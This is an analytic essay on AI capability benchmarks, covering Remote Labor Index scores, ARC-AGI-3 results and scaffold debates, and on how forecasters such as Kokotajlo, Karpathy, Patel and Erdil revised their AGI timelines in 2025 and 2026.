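AI research is a tiny part of the economy, and OpenAI's definition of AGI covers most paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on a much wider range of jobs, using projects that freelancers have already completed, such as animated adverts, floor plans and browser games. People judge whether a client would accept the results. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

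### How the index works

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created the test, which they describe in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work, for $41 each on average. After removing unsuitable projects and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240, in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The largest categories include video, computer-aided design (CAD), graphic design, audio and architecture. According to the freelancers, the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

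The agent receives the client's brief, any accompanying files, a list of file formats the judges can open, and an instruction not to ask questions. Three judges then compare its work with the freelancer's. The project passes if at least two of them decide that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The agent's work is allowed small flaws if the freelancer's has them too. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

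Mazeika and colleagues first tried giving judges a detailed checklist for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. Tests of code and mathematics mostly avoid this problem because a computer can run a program or check a proof. It can't easily tell whether a cartoon looks professional, or whether a floor plan and a 3D model show the same room. The agent also has to deliver everything the client asked for, so one missing or broken file can make an otherwise good project fail.

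The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of their reliability because nearly all the work was bad. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of it would also agree 94% of the time. The team's own checks are better evidence. It reviewed every piece of AI work that the judges had accepted and found no wrongly rejected work in a sample of 50. But most of the 2025 work had glaring faults, so these checks don't show how well the judges would handle work that was nearly good enough.

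### An apartment redesign

In one project, a client wants to redesign an apartment and supplies a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements. The client asks for three bathroom designs, each with realistic images, a materials board and a 3D model. The client also asks for six furniture layouts, lighting and electrical plans for the best layout, and a clean CAD version of the scanned plan.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a mid-2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, shows how three newer models did. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but made it with an image generator. The picture was supposed to show its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. Claude Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed 3D model of the three, but its work wasn't good enough for a client to accept.

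The failures in 2025 were often more basic. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' comments on about 400 attempts and found poor quality in 46%, missing or unfinished parts in 36%, corrupt or unusable files in 18%, and inconsistencies between files in 15%. Some attempts had several faults. Typical failures included an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

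Agents did best at audio, images, reports and interactive charts. For example, they could separate a singer's voice from the music or make a pair of Halloween adverts. They did much worse when they had to look at or try out their work to find its faults, as in architecture and game development.

### From six projects to 99

The table adds later results from the Center for AI Safety and from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model. The last column gives the whole number of projects, out of 240, that matches each published percentage.

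| Model | Automation rate | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no uncertainty ranges. Treating the projects as a random sample of similar work gives a range of about 35% to 48% for Fable 5.2 and 1% to 5% for Manus. The rise from Manus to Fable 5.2 is far too large to be luck, but the difference between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could be, since it is a single project.

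Part of the rise comes from a better set-up. In 2025 agents could spend up to $30 on each project but spent $2.34 on average. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. A second agent, the critic, also reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results, but doesn't say by how much. Running a 2025 model in the new set-up would help show how much of the rise comes from the set-up and how much from better models.

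The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is harder to explain, because the score more than doubled between two versions of the same model. One plausible cause is that Fable 5.2 is much better at visual work. Anthropic reports that its score for reading charts rose from 45% to 73%. thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that it scored 83% on a CAD benchmark, where the best earlier Claude model scored 65%. Anthropic also says that it can make animations and videos with sound by writing code. If so, some of the gain may come from writing code to do other kinds of work, which would suit a client just as well.

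Other tests of professional work show a smaller gain or none. Opus 5.5 scores about half as high as Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index but is slightly ahead on AA-Briefcase when judges compare the models' work directly. thezvi thinks the index alone establishes that Fable 5.2 can do important tasks that were previously impossible. That seems right for some design and media work, but the AA-Briefcase result is a reason not to assume that Fable 5.2 is twice as good at office work in general.

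### Who ran and judged the latest tests

Anthropic published the 41.3% figure on November 9, 2026, when it released Fable 5.2. The model ran at "high" effort, which is below its maximum, while the other models in the comparison ran at their highest available effort. The setting therefore doesn't obviously favour Fable 5.2, which might do better with more effort.

Scale Labs normally organises the human judging. Anthropic's product page doesn't say whether Scale Labs did so this time or who ran the agents, and refers readers to a separate document for the methods. Who judged the work matters because AI judges have been far too generous. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. On newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. If an AI judge had inflated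 Fable 5.2's score by similar factors, the real rate would be 14% to 18%.

That probably didn't happen, since the index defines its automation rate by human judgment. But human judges can be too generous as well. Mazeika and colleagues asked judges to spend no more than 20 minutes on each project, and the judges took 11 on average. This was usually enough to notice that a file wouldn't open or that most of a video was missing. It may not be enough to notice that a good-looking 3D model has the wrong dimensions, which a client might discover only when trying to use it.

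### What the index leaves out

An agent could score 100% on the test and still be bad at much of what people do for a living. The test excludes jobs that involve talking to clients, working in a team or doing anything physical. It also excludes work that takes time to assess, such as improving a website's position in search results. It doesn't cover long-term employment, in which people learn how an organisation works and remember what went wrong before.

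Some exclusions make agents look worse, though. Mazeika and colleagues left out most writing jobs because AI could already do many of them. Agents also can't ask questions or receive later corrections, which would be the easiest way to fix a misunderstanding. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously difficult 1941 literature course as a fun website. The first version, the only one the index would have judged, was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game. The AI fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself.

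The published scores also don't measure how often an agent could repeat its success. Fable 5.2 could complete as many as 41% of the projects three times in a row, if it always completes the same ones, or as few as 7%, if it has an equal chance on each. Some other tests measure this. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet benchmark correctly in all five attempts.

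It would also be useful to score a second freelancer on each project. The original freelancer's work passes by definition, but another professional given the same brief, with no chance to ask questions, would sometimes fail, just as some human-written code failed in METR's test with open-source maintainers. If the second freelancer passed 70% of the time, for example, Fable 5.2's 41% would be about 59% of the human rate.

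### What 41% means for AGI

In 2025 the best agent succeeded on six projects, which could all have come from a few niches. Ninety-nine successes are much less likely to have come from so few, because the projects are so varied and the index leaves out most writing. Anthropic gives no breakdown by field, so agents may still fail at nearly everything in some fields. The sixteenfold rise is still good evidence that agents can now do many more kinds of paid work than they could a year earlier.

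Failures fell by about 40%, from 234 projects to 141, which looks less dramatic than the rise in the automation rate. A client would still reject most of Fable 5.2's work. OpenAI's definition of AGI also requires a system to outperform people, whereas the automation rate counts work that is only as good as the freelancer's. So Fable 5.2 doesn't meet the definition even on these projects, which suit an agent unusually well because one person could do them alone from a written brief.

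Tests at a real employer support this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but he uses a looser definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer, and he acknowledges that it leaves out most actual jobs.

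A system can be economically useful well before it meets either definition, if failed attempts cost little. Suppose an agent spends $150, the limit for Fable 5, on every project. At Fable 5's success rate, each accepted project would cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's price of $633. At Fable 5.2's rate, it would cost about $360. These figures exclude the cost of checking the work and the harm from bad work that goes unnoticed, but they show how a higher success rate can suddenly make agents worth using.

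Clients may also change what they hire freelancers to do. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. A fixed set of past projects can't capture such changes. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having trained too narrowly for the test, would probably have the general abilities to learn new jobs as they appeared. That is plausible for a system that scores close to 100%, but much less so for one that scores 41%.

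When agents might reach that level is very uncertain. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best agent's automation rate rose from 2.5% to about 41%, a 27-fold improvement in its odds of success (from 6:234 to 99:141). Another 27-fold improvement would bring the rate to about 95% by the end of 2027. But the past improvement depended partly on bigger budgets and better scaffolds, and the remaining projects may be harder.

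METR's method for extrapolating progress doesn't help much here, because it depends on tasks becoming harder for AI as they take people longer. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates on these projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the human hours increased. In mid-2026, models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still couldn't transcribe music that a skilled professional could write down quickly.

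## ARC-AGI-3: learning an unfamiliar task

The projects in the Remote Labor Index are real work, but models may have trained on thousands of similar adverts, floor plans and browser games. Success on these projects is therefore weak evidence of intelligence as François Chollet defines it. ARC-AGI-3, the latest test based on his definition, is a set of games that come without instructions. In March 2026 the leading AI models scored under 1% on it. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%.

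### Why a high score can mean little

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that developers can make a system skilled at almost any task by building in their own knowledge of the task or by giving the system a vast amount of practice. Neither method necessarily makes the system better at learning something else.

In the 1970s many people thought that playing chess required the full range of human reasoning. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue then beat the world champion in 1997, using methods that were useful only for similar board games. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top players, but it could play only a restricted version with 16 characters instead of over 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways within days to beat it reliably.

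Chollet's extreme case is a program that plays a game by looking up the nearest situation in a giant table that lists the right move for each one. With enough rows, the program could play any video game superbly, but it would still have no moves for a game that wasn't in the table.

Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and new experience into new skills, over some range of tasks. Suppose one agent wins a game in 50 moves without having seen anything like it, and another wins in 40 after practising on a million similar games. The first agent is more intelligent in Chollet's sense, even though the second plays better. He also treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, so there is no particular score at which it begins.

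We can safely assume that a person who plays chess well is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. The same assumption about an AI agent could be wrong, since the agent may have acquired its skill in a way that wouldn't work for new tasks. On this view, a video of an agent building a website is weak evidence of general intelligence unless the viewer knows how much similar work was in its training.

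Two papers criticize the definition of intelligence as efficient learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that it could measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether intelligence is only efficient learning, though it says efficient learning is a sign of it.

Efficient learning may also matter less to anyone who defines AGI by paid work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, says in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that today's models can already automate a field if they know enough about it and their results can be checked exactly. Companies might train AI for one field after another until it did most paid work, even if it never learned as efficiently as a person. The date of AGI would then depend largely on how quickly they could buy training data and reliable checks for each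 field.

### How the games work

The first two ARC-AGI tests used static puzzles, in which the test-taker worked out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3 uses games played on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

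In one public game, s5i5, clicking certain squares changes the length or direction of coloured pieces. A player has to discover this by clicking around, then work out which arrangement completes the level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces some of the notes that the model kept as it played, which it wrote in its own algebra-like shorthand. They listed the coordinates of the controls, including one that rotated a piece and others that seem to have shortened or lengthened one. By level 8 the model was tracking the length of each piece and writing short plans, such as extending one piece to 3, retracting another to 2 and then shortening the first to 1.

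Players rarely win by pressing keys at random. In ls20, another public game, random play would win the first level about once in 355 attempts. First levels are meant to be easy, and for other levels ARC Prize set a limit of one random win in 10,000 attempts.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. ARC Prize has published 25 and keeps 55 "semi-private" ones for testing companies' models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less with them. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) found that coding agents could get almost perfect scores on the public games, but couldn't rule out that the newer models had been trained on those games. ARC Prize never puts public-game scores on its official leaderboard.

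ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished it on their first attempt. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

The score depends on the number of moves as well as on winning. If people need *h* moves to complete a level and the agent needs *a*, then

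level score = (*h* / *a*)²

with a cap slightly above 1. Later levels count for more, and a level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. An agent that finished every level of every game but needed twice as many moves as people would score only 25%. A low score can therefore hide a fair amount of success. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes before each one.

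ARC Prize made the scoring easier soon after launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, *h* was originally the second-best result among ten people. It is now the median result among those who completed the level. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% at launch and 0.5% in the later version of the paper, so the change explains little of what followed.

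### From under 1% to 100%

The table gives scores in ARC Prize's standard set-up and in a set-up adapted to each company's models. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 come from two articles in The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, and thezvi also reports those for Claude Fable 5.2.

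| Model | Standard set-up | Company's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

When GPT-5.6 Sol came out, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would reach the top of the scale by the end of the year if the trend continued. GPT-6 Astra did so in early September, at least in OpenAI's set-up.

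In OpenAI's set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it could finish the games, but found that once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as people did.

People are still cheaper than AI agents. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. But GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score cost $4,100 in total, so people may not stay cheaper for long.

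### Whether the scaffold counts

In the standard set-up, the model has no tools and gets the same short instructions as every other model, which begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Between moves, it keeps only the notes it has written. The company's set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses older material when the record gets too long.

The set-up affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. The model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up at its highest reasoning setting, but 96.7% in OpenAI's set-up with reasoning set to "none". It could evidently work out the rules of nearly all the games, so it probably lost most of its points in the standard set-up because it managed its memory badly, either taking poor notes or forgetting its reasoning.

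ARC Prize has good reason to be strict about scaffolds, because the test is supposed to measure the AI's intelligence and a clever scaffold can contain a lot of its designers' intelligence. A scaffold from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0% on another. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a scaffold called Prime Agent. With Opus 5, Prime Agent had scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, but on the hardest of DiG-bench's text-based discovery games it did no better than Opus 5 in a basic scaffold. In Chollet's terms, the designers of such scaffolds may have added skill at one kind of game rather than intelligence. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes a related criticism of OpenAI for using the 99.9% score to support its talk of an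 AGI era.

OpenAI replies that every benchmark measures the set-up along with the model. Leaving memory out would also be an odd way to compare AI with people, because ARC Prize's human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. They would surely have done worse if they had had only their notes to rely on.

Chollet has accepted much of this. The Decoder reports that he rules out scaffolds made for ARC-AGI-3 or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that any customer can use. This rule is sensible, because a better memory gives the model no information about the games. The 99.9% and 100% scores count under this rule, and The Next Web's headline separates the model from its set-up too sharply. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score, though it still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up.

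The standard set-up is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but even the ranking depends on the set-up. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points in the standard set-up and trails it by about two in the companies' own set-ups.

### General learning or practice for the test

ARC Prize believes that training aimed at ARC-AGI-1 and 2, deliberate or not, helped models master them. A company could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions a program marked as correct. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, although the instructions hadn't mentioned ARC or the code.

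Companies could do the same with lookalikes of the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize intends its official leaderboard to discount such practice, but it can't discount practice it doesn't know about. This is a serious gap by Chollet's own standard, because the score measures only how much experience a model needs during a game, while his definition also considers how much it had beforehand.

Opus 5 raised the most suspicion because Anthropic developed it after the format had become public. ARC Prize attributed its jump in score to stronger logical reasoning, and Anthropic didn't explain it. Guanghan Ning, who had built a separate test of puzzles with hidden rules, saw a much smaller improvement on that test. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a less familiar game. Ning thought this was consistent with training on similar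 puzzles. ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt replied that one bad game could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3.

A fuller version of the test supports Ning's view that the gains were uneven. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 17 private games in which the player draws a path across a grid without knowing which paths the rules allow. The scoring formula is close to ARC Prize's. Opus 5 scored 30.6 out of 100 on the first five levels, a third higher than Opus 4.8's 22.8, while the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 was twentyfold. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.6, slightly below Opus 5, but scored twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3.

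These results are compatible with real gains on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra did better than Opus 5 at the longer challenge, finishing all 20 levels in 10 of 85 runs, compared with two for Opus 5. Its 23% completion rate understates how often it solved the levels it tried, because each run ended at the first level it couldn't solve. All the models in this comparison used the same simple scaffold, and GPT-6 Astra might have done much better with OpenAI's memory features.

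But the test does suggest that models still have trouble working out the rules of an unfamiliar task, which is what ARC-AGI-3 is about. On the public games, Opus 5 often couldn't discover the rules, but it followed them almost perfectly when Ning and colleagues supplied them, and its score rose from 59.9 to 97.8.

Some of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 may also have come from better vision. Battleday and colleagues turned five of its games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the semi-private games, beat all five in about as many steps as people took. ARC Prize had argued that seeing the grid wasn't the obstacle, since Opus 4.6 could win with the Duke scaffold. But that scaffold let the model analyse the grid with code, which may have compensated for poor vision. The text versions could also have made the games easier in another way, for example by showing which squares belonged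 to the same object.

Training for a test can also improve general learning. Ning and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 22 of their public games. Its score on the private games, which had different rules, rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it gained an average of 4.1 percentage points on four other tests of discovery. These gains are small, and the same training didn't help a smaller model. Still, a company that trained a much larger model on far more games might get some general ability as well as skill at the games. Ning compares this to coding, where models first mastered narrow benchmarks and later became useful for many kinds of work.

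ARC Prize reasonably calls GPT-6 Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, without claiming that it is AGI. Leading models can now learn many short, self-contained games that they would have failed in March, whatever mixture of reasoning, vision and practice made this possible. But the games always respond to a move in the same way and have fixed goals. Human testers spent a median of 7.4 minutes on each attempt, so a perfect score is weak evidence that an agent could learn a job that takes a new employee months.

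## How forecasters changed their AGI dates in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters used results like these to estimate when AGI would arrive. Between April 2025 and November 2026, several of the best known changed their dates by years, and some moved them later before moving them earlier. They were forecasting different events, from AI that can replace a company's programmers to AI that can do every job, so a later date doesn't always mean the forecaster is more sceptical.

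### The AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a volunteer on the project, describes this as faster than the team thought most likely overall. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and other members' medians were later.

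Kokotajlo's mode, or single most likely year, was 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the rest to later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. In the winter of 2025–26, the Guardian, the Washington Post and other newspapers compared the AI Futures Project's old mode with its new medians, which made the delay look longer than it was. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects this mistake.

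AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) did, however, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before then. An "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median date for one was then late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032.

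About three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. They had concluded from METR's revised tasks and its results for new models that time horizons were doubling every four months or so, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new doubling rate, so his impression of one model may account for about a third of the change in his date.

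In August the team added a second method, because nobody knew which time horizon an Automated Coder would need. It used coding uplift, meaning how many times as fast programmers work with AI as without it. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace:

months until an Automated Coder = *D* · log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Here *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at which AI could replace the programmers, and *D* is the doubling time in months. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's estimates as *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *D* = 5. These imply 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. But Kokotajlo thought today's uplift could be as low as 1.04, the bottom of the range from METR's second trial with developers. That would take almost nine doublings and move the date back two years, to spring 2030.

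The biggest change came in November, after METR's review of Anthropic, and concerned two more demanding milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In August, Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. On November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

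They took METR's findings to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. When they kept only the simulated futures in which it happened, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

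The model has just been badly wrong, so its few surviving futures are an unreliable guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. METR's measurement could also be wrong, since its range of uncertainty was wide. Eight days after the new forecasts, OpenAI published its own data. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a metric similar to METR's. OpenAI's agents are about as good as Anthropic's, so if AI were the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI should have seen something similar.

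Even some people who share the team's worries thought it had gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and adds that people who needed METR's report to change their minds should have changed them months earlier.

### Andrej Karpathy

In the October 2025 interview where he described the march of nines, Karpathy told Patel that agents able to work like an employee or an intern were about a decade away. He said existing agents couldn't remember what people taught them, weren't good enough at using a computer, and had been little help with nanochat, a small language model project whose code was unlike most of what they had trained on.

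On December 26 Karpathy wrote on X that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He thought he could be ten times as powerful if he learned to combine the tools that had appeared over the past year. Many programmers felt the same way that winter.

Karpathy's post gave no new date for AGI. It was about programming, where he could check an agent's work himself, but most of his reasons for expecting AGI to take a decade also applied to other jobs. An agent can get much better at coding and still be unable to remember last month's instructions or handle an unfamiliar office system. His change of tone is good evidence that coding agents had improved, but it doesn't show that he had abandoned his ten-year forecast.

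### Dwarkesh Patel

Patel told the Limitless Podcast in July 2025 that there was a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. His main objection to earlier dates was that models couldn't learn on the job as people do. Early in 2026, he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, when he wrote *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

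METR's review was part of the reason, but Patel's main argument starts from mathematics. He accepts Toby Ord's point that AI has shown little ability to ask deep questions or open up new fields. That is a serious limitation in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand things as well as prove them. AI companies mostly want methods that make their models better, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields might be enough to find such methods. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers published it in 2017, but Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks they could have found it two years earlier from ideas that already existed.

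The next step in the argument is from better AI research to better AI in general. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) points out that people invented the transformer for translation and then found that it also worked for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and those methods also spread to other tasks. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

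One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that someone must first define a measure of progress that an AI can't game, and that this is most of the work of making AGI. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters a new video game. The first is precise, but a model can get better at predicting text without becoming a dependable employee. The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 showed that companies can also train for the second. Wu's objection therefore still holds for the abilities that are hardest to measure, including the judgment that agents lacked when they tried to do research alone.

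Patel used to think that someone would have to fix the inability of models to learn on the job before AI could transform the world. He now thinks that AI systems working as researchers could help to fix this weakness while they still have it. He hasn't concluded that models can now learn on the job, and he says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but still couldn't be his video editor.

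### Ege Erdil

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives much later dates. Introducing him on a podcast in April 2025, Patel said Erdil expected AGI in 2045 or later. In November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). If both dates refer to the same event, his forecast may have moved about five years earlier. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, put the chance above 50%.

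They differ mainly over the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep making AI research more efficient on a roughly fixed supply of computer chips, with each improvement speeding up the next. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability.

Suppose the first tenfold gain in efficiency takes a year. If each further gain takes 30% less time than the one before, because better AI does the research, the first five gains take less than three years in total. If each takes 30% more time, because the easy ideas run out, they take nine. AI speeds up research in both cases and the first year looks the same, so METR's estimate of Anthropic's current speed can't settle the disagreement. Observers would need to see whether the next improvements come faster after AI has taken over much of the work.

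Erdil's median is late even though he expected rapid progress in the near future. For 2027 he predicted AI that could beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and could control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But it notes that Lifland and Mechanize, a start-up that Erdil co-founded, disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Someone who thinks benchmarks reveal little can see scores rise sharply and barely change their AGI date.

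### The dates side by side

The table gives each forecast with the event it is about.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Median 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
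| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that work like employees | About a decade |
| Patel | July 2025 | AGI | 60% by 2040 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI equal to the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
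| Erdil | November 2026 | AI better than any expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Erdil's 2040 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 are 13 years apart, but only part of the gap is disagreement, because the dates are for different milestones. A company could replace its researchers years before robots replaced plumbers. The fairest comparison is between Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% or more, since both answered nearly the same question. Both men agreed that the difference wasn't huge. The project's later forecasts also apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a pause wouldn't prove them wrong.

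Small changes in wording can matter even more than the choice of forecaster. Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for all occupations until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The survey is too old to represent what researchers think now, but the gap is a good reason to distrust any date given without a precise question.

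### Which updates held up best

None of these AGI dates has passed, so people can judge only the short-term predictions and whether each revision went in the right direction.

So far, revisions based on measured trends have done best. The AI Futures Project's April move to a doubling time of about four months looks right, because METR later measured 3.6 months. The *AI 2027* scenario has also done fairly well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the team had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

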